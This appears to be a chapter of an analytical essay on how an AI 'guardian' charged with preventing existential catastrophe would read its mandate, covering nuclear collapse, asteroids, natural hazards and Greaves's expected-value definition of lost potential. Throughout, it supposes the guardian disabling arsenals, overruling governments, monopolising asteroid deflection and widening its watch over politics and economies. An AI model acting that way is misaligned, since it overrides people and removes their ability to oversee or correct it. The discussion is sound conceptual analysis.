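In the Rodriguez scenario closest to the test case of a nuclear war with survivors, 90% of the world's population dies, infrastructure is severely damaged, and smoke from burning cities causes a nuclear winter, cooling the Earth for a decade at most. About 800 million people survive the initial catastrophe. Millions of them starve, but she expects hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions to live on stored food, then by fishing, farming where it was still possible, or growing food in ways that need neither warmth nor regular rain. Radioactive fallout would kill more people, but not everyone. She judges it very unlikely that the war would lead directly to extinction.

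On the collapse reading, the guardian must also ask whether the survivors' descendants would rebuild:

P(permanent collapse) = P(war) × P(collapse | war) × P(no recovery | collapse)

Suppose that a crisis has a 10% chance of becoming an all-out war, and that the war would certainly cause civilisation to collapse. On Rodriguez's figures, the chance that civilisation would then never recover is between 0.01% and 3%, so the crisis carries a 0.001% to 0.3% risk of permanent collapse. A guardian with a risk ceiling of 0.1% must intervene if the risk is 0.3%, but must leave the crisis alone if it is 0.001%.

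The guardian also has to allow for a mistake in the forecast, as Ord and colleagues did for the collider. Suppose it accepts the most optimistic estimate but sees a 20% chance that the argument behind that estimate is flawed, and a 10% chance of no recovery if the argument is flawed. The chance of no recovery is then about 2%, nearly all of it from the possible flaw. This raises the risk from the crisis to 0.2%, which is over the ceiling. Since forecasts about thousands of years of history are unlikely to be much more reliable than this, a cautious guardian would try to prevent every global collapse, including those that people would probably recover from.

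Waiting for better evidence does not help much, because a thousand years after the war, a society of subsistence farmers might still be on course to industrialise. Rodriguez's pessimistic range for how long that could take runs to 33,000 years. Strictly speaking, only the survivors' extinction would prove that they were never going to rebuild.

So the guardian has to act before the missiles are launched. It might disable them, take control of the arsenals, or impose a settlement on unwilling governments. Bostrom says that a smaller nuclear war, for instance between India and Pakistan, is not an existential risk, because it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential. The guardian would have to leave such a war alone, however many people it killed, unless the fighting seemed likely to draw in the great powers. It would still have to follow every regional crisis closely enough to judge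 whether that was likely.

The guardian could also reduce the risk without intervening in the war, by protecting seed stores, libraries and some easily mined coal so that a collapse would be easier to reverse. Keeping that coal in the ground would involve the guardian in peacetime energy policy, and limiting extreme warming would involve it even more deeply. The narrower definition gave it reason to interfere in these matters only where they affected survival.

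Counting irrecoverable collapse as an existential catastrophe also widens what an AI would have to watch, because civilisation can fall without any single dramatic cause. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, treat existential risk as the product of a hazard, the vulnerability of human systems to it, and their exposure. A weak institution or widespread distrust of the authorities might look minor, yet turn a survivable shock into a collapse. On this view, an AI that watched only arsenals and laboratories could miss much of the danger, but watching everything that makes societies fragile would mean watching most of politics and economic life.

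### A threshold that needs no permanence

The guardian could avoid forecasting the distant future if the mandate covered any sufficiently large disaster. Bostrom supplies a threshold of this kind in his 2019 paper, where "civilizational devastation" means any destructive event at least as bad as one of the following:

- the death of 15% of the world's population, which today would be about 1.2 billion people
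- a fall of more than 50% in global economic output that lasts for more than a decade

He did not intend this as a definition of existential catastrophe. The paper is about what would justify much stronger surveillance and world government, and he argues that a disaster need not be permanent to justify them. Even people who distrust surveillance would presumably want far more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. He mentions a separate version of his hypothesis for existential catastrophes.

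If a mandate adopted the threshold anyway, it would admit many more events:

| Event | Extinction reading | Collapse reading | Devastation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A virus kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A nuclear war kills 90% and nobody ever rebuilds | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same war, with recovery after 500 years | No | No | Yes |
| A pandemic kills half of humanity but the power stays on | No | No | Yes |
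| World output falls by 60% for 15 years, with few deaths | No | No | Yes |
| A permanent dictatorship keeps everyone fed | No | No | No |

A catastrophe can cross the threshold and still be far from irrecoverable collapse, as with the pandemic that kills half of humanity. Rodriguez doubts that such a pandemic would make civilisation collapse at all, since the four billion survivors would probably keep critical systems running in at least some places. The threshold is also crossed by the pathogen that could kill billions but not everyone, which the guardian had to ignore on the extinction reading. The Black Death killed perhaps a tenth of the people then alive, which is not enough deaths on their own to cross the threshold.

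This definition is much easier to apply. The guardian would know within about a decade whether an event had qualified, and beforehand it would have to predict deaths and economic output over years instead of the course of history over millennia. But the guardian's action scope would grow to cover economic policy, because a long enough depression would count. The threshold is still narrower than the potential reading, since it excludes any permanent loss that comes without mass death or economic ruin.

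A deadline for recovery could separate irrecoverable collapses from recoverable ones. For example, a collapse might count as irrecoverable if civilisation had not recovered within a century. A short deadline makes the forecast easier but includes more temporary disasters, while a very long one brings back the difficulty of judging in advance whether humanity could ever rebuild.

### A guardian that only helps people rebuild

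A narrower design would let the war happen and repair the damage afterwards. The guardian would survive the collapse in protected facilities, then teach the survivors to farm, make medicines and build power stations. This appears to meet the mandate on the collapse reading, because a collapse that the guardian reverses is not permanent. The guardian would also not have to overrule any government before the war.

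Recovery might be quick with this help. China cut the share of its workers in agriculture from about 80% to 25% in 50 years by using technology and knowledge that other countries already had. Existential Crunch estimates that survivors of a global collapse would need about 500 years to make the same shift, because they would have no industrialised countries to learn from. A guardian could take the place of those countries, although it would have to supply machines and fuel as well as instructions.

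If a war killed 90% of a population of eight billion, 7.2 billion people would die before the guardian did anything. It could save many of the remaining 800 million by handing out food immediately, but hardly any if it had to wait until recovery had clearly failed. A comment in the discussion thread *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* makes the same point about a bunker from which people could rebuild society. The bunker would matter only in a catastrophe close to extinction and would not protect the world from devastation.

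The guardian might also fail. It would need its own electricity, spare parts and computer chips, all of which depend on systems that a collapse destroys. Governments might also take greater risks if they expected the guardian to rebuild whatever they destroyed. Liu and colleagues warn of a similar moral hazard, in which simple fixes for existential risk give politicians an excuse to avoid costlier reforms. The risk would also grow if the guardian allowed repeated collapses. Even with a 97% chance of recovery each time, the chance of recovering from ten in a row is only about 74%, and less if each new civilisation uses up more of the accessible fuel.

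The design also makes the mandate circular. If the guardian is going to reverse a collapse, the collapse is not permanent, so it is not an existential catastrophe. It therefore falls outside the mandate, and the guardian must leave it alone. But if the guardian leaves it alone, the collapse may well be permanent, in which case the guardian should have reversed it. By the same reasoning, a guardian that can rebuild civilisation could class nearly every collapse as recoverable and conclude that it has no duty to prevent them.

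The natural repair is to judge permanence by what would happen if the guardian did nothing. A collapse that people could not reverse unaided would then count as an existential catastrophe, and the guardian could either prevent it or undo it. This removes the circularity but does not determine which it should do, even though prevention would save billions of lives that rebuilding would not. The instruction to leave everything else alone does not determine this either, because both options interfere in human affairs. Stopping a war means overruling governments for a time, while rebuilding could leave the survivors dependent on the guardian for generations and give it great influence over the society that emerges.

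The repair has a harsher consequence for collapses from which people would probably recover by themselves. If the risk of permanent collapse were below the ceiling, the guardian would have no authority to help, even if it could cut the survivors' recovery from 3,700 years to 50.

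## Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards

The pathogens, replicators and wars considered so far all begin with something people do, but asteroid impacts do not. A mandate to block threats might seem not to cover them, since in ordinary speech a threat often comes from someone who means harm. A guardian that interpreted "threat" this way would let a ten-kilometre asteroid hit the Earth.

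All three readings define existential catastrophe by its outcome, regardless of cause, so the mandate covers natural hazards unless it explicitly excludes them.

There is a reasonable case for leaving natural hazards out of an AI's mandate. Bostrom argues that the greatest existential risks of the next century or two come from our own activities, so an AI that ignored natural hazards would leave only a small risk uncovered. It would also need less physical power, because it would never have to move an asteroid. People can already do part of that work themselves.

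The main objection to limiting the mandate to human-caused catastrophes is that an asteroid impact would destroy as much as a war with the same death toll. Natural and human causes are also hard to separate. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, give two examples: modern travel could spread a natural disease that once would have stayed local, and a government could mistake a minor asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. An AI limited to preventing human-caused catastrophes would have to stop an asteroid that a saboteur had nudged towards the Earth but ignore an identical one that nobody had touched. And if it had confiscated the world's nuclear weapons to prevent a war, it might have taken away people's best means of deflecting a large asteroid.

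### How often the hazards occur

Small impacts are much more common than large ones. The asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, was about 19 metres across and released as much energy as 500 kilotonnes of TNT, according to *A Near-Earth Object Model Calibrated to Earth Impactors* (2025). *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) simulated five million near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to ours) to estimate how often bodies over 140 metres hit the Earth. Three of the simulated objects hit, which implies about one impact every 11,000 years. The estimate is rough because it is based on so few hits. Two would have implied one impact every 17,000 years, and four would have implied one every 8,000.

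*NEOMOD 3* (2024) estimates 1.51 to 1.74 impacts per million years by objects over a kilometre across, and cites an earlier estimate of 16 to 32 per billion years for those over five kilometres. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues collected estimates for other hazards. Two of these, for eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, differ by a factor of about 65.

| Hazard | Average interval | Source |
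|---|---|---|
| Impact, over 140 m | 11,000 years | *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* |
| Impact, over 1 km | 570,000 to 660,000 years | *NEOMOD 3* |
| Impact, over 5 km | 31 to 63 million years | Earlier estimate in *NEOMOD 3* |
| Supereruption, over 1,000 km³ | 17,000 or 1.1 million years | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues |
| Flood basalt (vast outpouring of lava) | 32 million years | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues |
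| Nearby supernova (exploding star) | 100 million years | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues |
| Gamma-ray burst (intense beam of radiation from space) | 170 million years | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues |

None of these figures is a probability of extinction. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago. Some researchers think it nearly wiped out humanity, but archaeologists have found evidence of communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it.

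Bostrom left supervolcanoes, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts off his list of bangs because he thought them too unlikely to end humanity. In *The precipice*, Ord takes eruptions more seriously. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 10,000 from a supervolcano, 1 in a million from an asteroid or comet and 1 in a billion from a stellar explosion. His total for natural risks is also about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all risks together.

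### What 200,000 years of survival imply

A list of hazards omits any that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from how long humanity has lasted. They assume a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving for t years is

e^(−μt)

They then ask which yearly extinction risks would have made our survival so far very unlikely. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million, so they treat any higher risk as almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000 the chance would have been one in ten, which makes a higher risk unlikely. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers the one-in-ten limit to 1 in 870,000, the figure on which Rodriguez's recovery odds are based. These are upper limits, so the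 true risk could be far smaller.

The obvious objection is survivorship bias, since people can only find that their own world has survived, however likely its destruction was. The safety argument for the Brookhaven accelerator has the same weakness.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the length of the record is still informative. Suppose species like ours typically died out after 1,000 years and needed a million years, on average, to develop science. The few that developed it early by luck would look back on a history of about 1,000 years, whereas ours is at least 200,000 years long. When they model the arrival of science as a single chance event, correcting for the bias changes their limits by less than a factor of two.

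The objection works only if science takes about 200,000 years to develop, with almost no chance of arriving early. Every observer would then find a long record of human survival, however dangerous the world had been. The paper argues that this is implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. It also checks its limits against the survival of other species, which has less bearing on whether we exist to observe it. *Homo erectus*, for example, lasted more than 1.7 million years.

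The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined, which excludes nuclear weapons. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times the most cautious limit.

The limits also apply only to extinction. Our ancestors survived eruptions without power stations or global trade, so their survival is poor evidence that industrial civilisation would withstand one. Industry is about 250 years old, and over that period the same one-in-ten test excludes only yearly risks above about 1 in 110. An AI whose mandate also covers the collapse of civilisation therefore has much weaker grounds for treating natural risk as low.

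### Which impacts count

Bostrom thinks an asteroid would have to be more than a kilometre across, and probably three to ten, to cause human extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that the threat may begin at around five kilometres, where an impact would throw up enough dust and sulphur to severely disrupt photosynthesis. The object linked to the extinction of the dinosaurs was 10 to 15 kilometres across. The ten-kilometre asteroid among the test cases is dangerous enough that any reading of the definition would have the guardian stop it.

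A smaller body could bring down civilisation. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, put the rough threshold for global catastrophe at 1.5 kilometres. They expect such an impact to release the energy of 100,000 megatons of TNT, end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. Those losses alone would not satisfy the collapse reading, because civilisation would probably recover from much heavier ones. A guardian would therefore have to let the asteroid hit if it was confident of recovery, but would deflect it if it doubted its own forecast. The choice matters because bodies over one kilometre hit Earth roughly 50 to 100 times as often as bodies over five.

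An asteroid's size is also a poor guide to its danger if the impact could start a war. *Paradoxes of planetary defence*, in the London Review of Books, describes an asteroid that flattened 2,000 square kilometres of Siberian forest, and suggests that it might have set off a nuclear war if it had struck the same spot fifty years later. An AI charged only with preventing extinction could therefore have a reason to stop even an asteroid of that size, or at least to tell governments that the explosion was an asteroid impact.

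On the potential reading, slow changes matter as well as sudden ones. The Sun is gradually brightening, and Bostrom expects it to make the Earth uninhabitable in a billion years or so. On the extinction reading, an AI could ignore this for hundreds of millions of years, then move some people elsewhere. On the potential reading, it would have to act much sooner if humanity were losing the ability to leave. Bostrom estimates that the accessible universe could support at least 10³⁴ years of human life, while a billion people living on the Earth for a billion years would make up only 10¹⁸. A permanent ban on space settlement could therefore be an existential catastrophe long before the Sun harmed anyone.

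### A century or a million years

Whether natural risk matters to a guardian depends heavily on how far ahead it must look. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 per century, as in Ord's total, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n centuries is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

| Period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.01% |
| 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| 100,000 years | 9.5% |
| 1 million years | 63% |
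| 10 million years | 99.995% |

A guardian with a risk ceiling of 0.1% per century would not need to reduce natural risks. If the same ceiling applied to the next million years as a whole, the guardian would have to cut natural risk a thousandfold, from about 1 in 10,000 per century to about 1 in ten million. This assumes that people never improve their own defences or settle other planets, either of which would leave the guardian with less to do.

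Even on the long horizon, there is little urgency to build defences. Waiting a century to start carries a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, and technology may make defences cheaper and safer in the meantime. If the guardian followed maxipok, it would still start building them at once.

Some of the risk may be impossible to remove. Bostrom mentions vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the structure of space that would destroy everything it reached. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an estimate that it happens less than once in a billion years, which allows a chance of up to 0.1% over a million years. Without a better understanding of physics, the guardian could not show that it had met the ceiling for the longer period.

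### Finding an asteroid and moving it

The first step in defending against asteroids is to catalogue them. Astronomy (2025) reports that astronomers knew of about 200 asteroids over a kilometre across, or 20% of the total, when the US Congress ordered NASA to search for all of them in 1998. NASA now lists 874 and estimates that about 50 remain to be found. It also lists 11,373 asteroids over 140 metres across, and about 14,000 more have yet to be found.

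Searching for asteroids can lower the estimated risk of an impact without deflecting any of them. At the impact rate in *NEOMOD 3*, the chance that an asteroid over a kilometre across will hit the Earth in a given century is about 1 in 6,000. If none of the 874 already found is on course to hit us this century, and the 50 not yet found are no more likely to hit us than the rest, the chance falls to about 1 in 115,000.

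NASA's NEO Surveyor, a space telescope due for launch in September 2027, should find many of the smaller bodies not yet discovered. Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* explains that the telescope will detect asteroids by their heat, so it can find very dark ones and look closer to the Sun than ground telescopes can. NASA (2026) announced in October that the spacecraft's sunshade was ready.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 was a serious test of this system. Astronomers found it with a telescope in Chile in late 2024 and could not at first rule out an impact in 2032. On 27 January 2025 the estimated probability passed 1%. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent the United Nations its first formal warning, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). The estimate peaked at 3.1%, according to The Brighter Side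 of News' *Asteroid 2024 YR4 once feared to strike the Moon now appears harmless*, before further observations ruled out an impact on the Earth.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4% chance of hitting the Moon until February 2026, when the James Webb Space Telescope observed it again. In *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, the European Space Agency now predicts that it will miss by more than 20,000 kilometres. Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, puts its diameter at about 61 metres and reports that the new data rule out any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least a century.

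Like most of the laboratory inspections in the pathogen case, this was a false alarm, but checking it invaded nobody's privacy. An asteroid of that size could devastate a city, but that would not be an existential catastrophe on any reading, so the guardian would have to let it hit unless the impact seemed likely to start a much larger disaster.

Moving an asteroid is harder than finding one. In September 2022 NASA's DART mission crashed a spacecraft of about 570 kilograms, travelling at more than 22,000 kilometres an hour, into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres across that orbits a larger one. Military Aerospace's *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* reports that the collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit of 11 hours and 55 minutes by 33 minutes. According to ESA, this was much more than simulations had forecast. Its Hera spacecraft reached the pair in November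 2026 to find out why. The Russian-language report *Зонд Hera приблизлся к астероиду Диморф и показал новые детальные снимки* (2026) describes a crater as wide as the asteroid, a flattened side, chaotic rotation and hundreds of previously unknown boulders in orbit around the pair.

The method used in the test does not scale easily to the largest asteroids. At the same density, a ten-kilometre body has about 300,000 times the mass of Dimorphos, so the same push would change its speed by about 1/300,000 as much. Sagan and Ostro expected deflection to require several or many nuclear explosions of up to 20 megatons each, set off above the asteroid's surface. One large blast might break the asteroid apart, so they recommended steering it with smaller ones and measuring its path after each. Nuclear weapons in space would violate treaties of 1963 and 1967, but they presumed governments would relax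 these to save civilisation.

The guardian can therefore learn most of what it needs by watching the sky, but it may have to control more explosive power than any policing task requires. Watching the sky would cost far less than Bostrom's scheme for monitoring everyone, which would cost more than a trillion dollars a year. DART, a test of asteroid deflection, cost $330 million in total, according to Physics World's *European Space Agency launches Hera mission to investigate asteroid ‘crash-scene’*.

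Asteroids are also the easiest of these hazards to prevent, because they can be deflected. For a supervolcano, the guardian would have to relieve the pressure underground, if that is possible, or store enough food for people to survive the cold after an eruption. It could probably only shelter people from a nearby supernova.

### The deflection dilemma

Sagan and Ostro worried mainly that anyone who can turn an asteroid away from the Earth can also turn one towards it. Aiming an asteroid is harder than deflecting one, but not by orders of magnitude. They calculated that the asteroid 1991 OA could be sent into the Earth in 2070 with explosions totalling only about 60 megatons. They knew of no other way for a small number of nuclear weapons to destroy global civilisation.

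The search for dangerous asteroids also identifies ones that could be used as weapons. Sagan and Ostro expected that, of the roughly 100 large asteroids known in 1994, about one a century would pass close enough for someone to aim it at the Earth. They thought about 2,000 existed, which would raise the rate to one every five years. NASA's present figures imply a total of only about 920, which by the same proportion gives one about every 11 years.

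They doubted that deterrence would stop everyone. In 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of what the German people needed to survive, so a threat of retaliation might not have restrained him. They advised carrying out the survey but not building a deflector until the survey found an asteroid on a collision course. They expected many decades of warning, so waiting would add almost no risk, while a deflector built early could be misused at any point in those decades.

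The survey has since strengthened this argument. When the estimated chance of a large impact was 1 in 6,000 per century, a perfect deflector would have reduced the total risk if the chance of catastrophic misuse was lower than that. The estimate is now about 1 in 115,000, so the chance of misuse would have to be below this much smaller figure for the deflector to be worth having.

Some later writers are less worried about such weapons. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues against treating them as a serious danger. Ord considers it extremely unlikely that people will cause an asteroid strike, deliberately or by accident, but thinks this may still be more likely than a natural strike. Sagan and Ostro themselves conceded that many countries would be watching an easily moved asteroid, and that the repeated explosions might give an attacker away.

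This means the guardian must again watch people as well as asteroids. It must know who has rockets and nuclear explosives capable of moving an asteroid, including mining companies that might cause an accident. A guardian that nobody could overpower could keep all deflection technology to itself. This would avoid relying on the United Nations or a balance among many nations, which Sagan and Ostro thought "wildly unrealistic". But keeping a deflector ready would give anyone who corrupted the guardian another way to destroy civilisation, and an error in its instructions could have the same result. If the guardian could build a deflector quickly, it would do better to wait until one was needed.

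### Whether people could keep the task

Human institutions have done well at finding asteroids. Observatories in different countries can check one another's orbit calculations, and the warning about asteroid 2024 YR4 led to better measurements. Deflection is much less advanced. The Washington Times (2026) reports that NASA officials see no way to deflect an asteroid at present, despite the success of the DART test.

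The mandate could therefore make the guardian a backup. It would publish any orbit that threatened the Earth, leave people to respond, and intervene only on the last date when its own attempt would still be likely to work. Since Dimorphos moved much more than simulations had forecast, that date should leave time for a second attempt. Governments might stop paying for telescopes if they knew the guardian was watching, but people would certainly lose the skill to respond if it handled the whole task from the start.

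This arrangement works better for asteroids than for comets, because a comet from the outer solar system might arrive with only a few months' warning. Sagan and Ostro estimated that comets could make up as much as a quarter of the serious impact hazard. They thought an adequate defence against them was probably beyond our civilisation's means and would introduce even less acceptable risks. To stop a large comet, a guardian might need to keep a deflector ready at all times. It would have to accept either the danger of keeping one or the small chance that a comet would arrive when it had none.

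## Loss of potential: what the phrase means and who judges it

A loss of potential, unlike an asteroid impact, can be hard to recognise even after it has happened. If existential catastrophe is defined as a loss of potential, an AI responsible for preventing it needs some way to measure potential.

The standard definitions do not fully specify what "potential" means. In *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which Greaves regards as essentially equivalent to Bostrom's longer 2013 definition. Ord does not mention extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left. Like Bostrom, he means a permanent loss. According to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Ord thinks of potential as depending on the set of futures still open to us, but deliberately does not specify how.

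### Three ways to measure potential

Greaves tests three possible measures on a case called "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it highly likely to last until humanity dies out. There is about a 1% chance that someone will overthrow it. Suppose that extinction is worth 0, a future under this regime 0.5 and a free future 100, and that the expected value of the future just before the takeover was 60.

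Potential could be defined as the value of the best future that remains possible. This value was 100 before the takeover and is still 100 afterwards, because the regime might fall. A guardian using this measure would see no loss and let the takeover happen. Greaves adds that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a random quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. The guardian could ignore such remote possibilities, but it would then have to decide how improbable a future must be to be ignored. If the definition depends on probabilities anyway, it is more natural to use them throughout.

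This leads to expected value. After the takeover, the expected value of the future is

(0.01 × 100) + (0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 1.5

so the takeover has destroyed about 97.5% of the original 60. The guardian would have to prevent it, despite the chance of escape.

Ord also considers measuring potential by the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy. This has some appeal, since what people could achieve is different from what they will probably do. But Greaves objects that many catastrophes are catastrophic because we do not expect people to act well. The dictators are part of humanity and would give up power if they acted as well as they could, so on this measure the takeover destroys little potential. A takeover by an AI that no human could influence would destroy a great deal, because good behaviour by humans would not remove it. A guardian using this measure might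 therefore oppose an AI tyrant but tolerate an equally cruel human one.

Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is equivalent to expected value, and that dropping the word from the official definition would be less confusing. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. They came to this definition after considering a similar regime, from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. They found it unclear whether the regime's takeover is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. If it is not, the definition omits the kind of event we should try to avoid. If it is, and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent.

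On their definition, humanity suffers a second existential catastrophe if the hope of escape later disappears. In the example, this would reduce the expected value from about 1.5 to 0.5, a loss of two-thirds. But the result depends on how bad the regime is. If life under the comfortable dictatorship of the opening case is worth 10, the expected value with a 1% chance of escape is 10.9. Losing that chance reduces it by only 8%, so a guardian switched on after the takeover would have no duty to protect the last resistance movement.

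### The formula and the fraction that counts as large

Greaves's definition can be written with three quantities. Let E be the expected value of the future on present evidence, E(C) its expected value if event C happens, and E(X) its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × [E − E(X)]

The left side is the loss C would cause. The term in brackets is everything that depends on humanity's continued existence, and α is the fraction of it that counts as large.

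The formula subtracts E(X) to remove any value that has nothing to do with us, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet. Suppose those aliens contribute 1,000. The takeover then reduces the total from 1,060 to about 1,001.5, a loss of only 5.5%. The formula still gives 97.5%, because the aliens' 1,000 appears in E(X) as well as in E.

Greaves suggests setting α at 90%, but considers 50% reasonable too. She thinks this vagueness is desirable in a definition because the concept itself is vague. Vagueness would be less desirable in a mandate. If a regime would destroy 70% of the expected value of the future, the guardian must prevent it when α is 50% and leave it alone when α is 90%.

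*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out that definitions of this kind also need premises about the current expected value of the future, which the guardian would have to know. Suppose an event would reduce the expected value to 20. An optimistic guardian that puts the current value at 80 sees a loss of 75%, while a pessimistic one that puts it at 30 sees a loss of 33%. With α at 50%, only the optimist intervenes, so a guardian that is more pessimistic about the future prevents fewer events.

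Expected value requires probabilities, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective ones. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, meaning those that a given evaluator's evidence supports at a given time. Whether an event is a catastrophe then depends on the evidence used to judge it. She notes that this creates a difficulty with past events. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, the evidence available in 2023 already includes it, so the formula shows no loss. The natural answer is to judge the event by the evidence from before it happened, which would let the guardian call the dictatorship a catastrophe. The mandate would still have to specify whether the guardian should undo catastrophes that happened before it existed.

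The definition also depends on what "if event C happens" means. Suppose astronomers announce that an unstoppable asteroid is about to hit us. Anyone who hears the announcement should lower their estimate of the future's value, but the announcement itself does no damage. If the guardian calculated E(C) by treating the announcement as new evidence, it would classify the announcement as an existential catastrophe and might silence the astronomers. Greaves therefore prefers an operation called counterfactual imaging, which estimates what an event would bring about without treating it as evidence of earlier causes. The same operation gives the right answer in her Secret lock-in case, where people might discover that their dictatorship is permanent.

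### Helping someone across the road

An alternative would be to define existential catastrophe by the value an event actually destroys, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. In Greaves's example, helping somebody across the road slightly changes the timing of people's lives, and so which children are later born, and a century later the result is a permanent totalitarian takeover. On this definition, helping that person was an existential catastrophe.

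Greaves finds this arguably strange, though harmless as a guide to human decisions. Nobody could have foreseen the result, and refusing to help might just as easily have led to a dictatorship. It seems more natural to say that a harmless event caused a catastrophe than that it was one.

Counting only the harm contained in the event itself would secure that verdict, but it would also exclude the clearest examples of existential catastrophe, extinction and permanent dictatorship, because most of their harm is spread across the future. Greaves also considers requiring the chain from the event to the loss to be predictable, or robust to small changes in the starting conditions. This comes close to using expected value. On any evidence we could have, helping someone across the road is about as likely to prevent a dictatorship as to cause one, so it does not change the expected value of the future.

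A superintelligent guardian might have better evidence. If it somehow learned that a particular pedestrian's crossing would lead to a dictatorship, that crossing would be an existential catastrophe relative to its evidence, and the guardian would have grounds to delay the pedestrian. The more a guardian can foresee, the more catastrophes it will find in the same world, and the harder its interventions will be for anyone else to understand. Waiting to stop the takeover itself would usually be less intrusive, but would be justified only if it did not make failure much more likely.

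### When blocking becomes improving

Suppose that humanity is about to settle permanently into one of two futures, with equal probability. One is very good and worth 100, and the other is mediocre and worth 10. The expected value is

(0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 10) = 55

Settling into the mediocre future reduces this from 55 to 10, a loss of 82%. If the threshold α is 50%, that is an existential catastrophe, even though nobody has died and civilisation is intact. The guardian must prevent it, and the only alternative is the very good future, so a threat-blocking mandate requires the guardian to bring about the best outcome available. If α is 90%, the guardian can let people settle for the mediocre future.

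These numbers depend on a judgement about risk. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines quantities of value by comparing gambles. A mediocre future is worth 10 if a guarantee of it is as good as a 10% chance of the very good future and a 90% chance of extinction. Many people would much prefer the guarantee. Someone who would take the gamble only if the chance of the very good future exceeded 60% would value the mediocre future at 60. The expected value would then be 80, and settling for mediocrity would lose only 25% of it. The guardian therefore cannot tell whether mediocrity is a catastrophe until it knows how much risk of extinction would be worth taking to avoid a mediocre future.

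Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential eucatastrophe as an event after which the expected value of the future is much higher than before. J.R.R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. The origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe, and the rise of intelligence may have been another. Greaves lists the settlement of space and friendly advanced AI among possible future examples. The concept also helps classify the dictatorship that a revolt is unlikely to overthrow. If the revolt succeeds, humanity has suffered an existential catastrophe and then had an existential eucatastrophe, so the takeover can count as a catastrophe even though it did not last.

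The two concepts are hard to distinguish. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that Bostrom's definition compares us with the most optimistic potential we could reach, so "failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself ...". In the example of the two futures, making the very good future more likely reduces existential risk by the same amount. Greaves accepts that this often happens but gives two reasons why it need not.

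One is that the equivalence weakens when either future is already almost certain:

| Chance of the very good future | Expected value | Loss from settling for the mediocre future | Gain from reaching the very good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9 | 8% | 817% |
| 50% | 55 | 82% | 82% |
| 99% | 99.1 | 90% | 1% |

When the very good future has only a 1% chance, mediocrity is close to the status quo, so missing the better future is not a catastrophe. With α at 50%, mediocrity becomes a catastrophe once the chance of the very good future exceeds one in nine. A guardian would therefore have to prevent mediocrity only when the very good future is likely enough.

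The guardian's own abilities could also push the chance over that limit. If the guardian is able and willing to bring about the very good future, that future becomes likely, which raises the expected value and makes settling for less count as a catastrophe. To prevent this, the mandate could define expected value as what it would be if the guardian did nothing, much as it could define a collapse as permanent if people would not recover unaided.

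Greaves's other reason is more important for a threat-blocking mandate. She thinks it natural, though not obligatory, to require that a catastrophe be an event in a fairly full sense of the word. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is such an event, but never founding one is not. On this view, settling space could be a eucatastrophe without the failure to settle it being a catastrophe. Similarly, for a planet where life might have arisen but never did, Cotton-Barratt and Ord find it clearer to say that a eucatastrophe failed to occur than that a catastrophe stretched over billions of years.

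If the mandate covers only events, the guardian need not intervene if humanity never gets round to settling space. But Bostrom's classification counts permanent plateauing as a catastrophe. Bostrom mentions that many regions have had great difficulty building institutions that support growth, so progress could stall without anyone deciding to stop it. On his definition, the guardian would have to watch schools, research budgets and economic institutions, and perhaps restart science if it stalled. On Greaves's view, it could ignore the stall unless some event had caused it.

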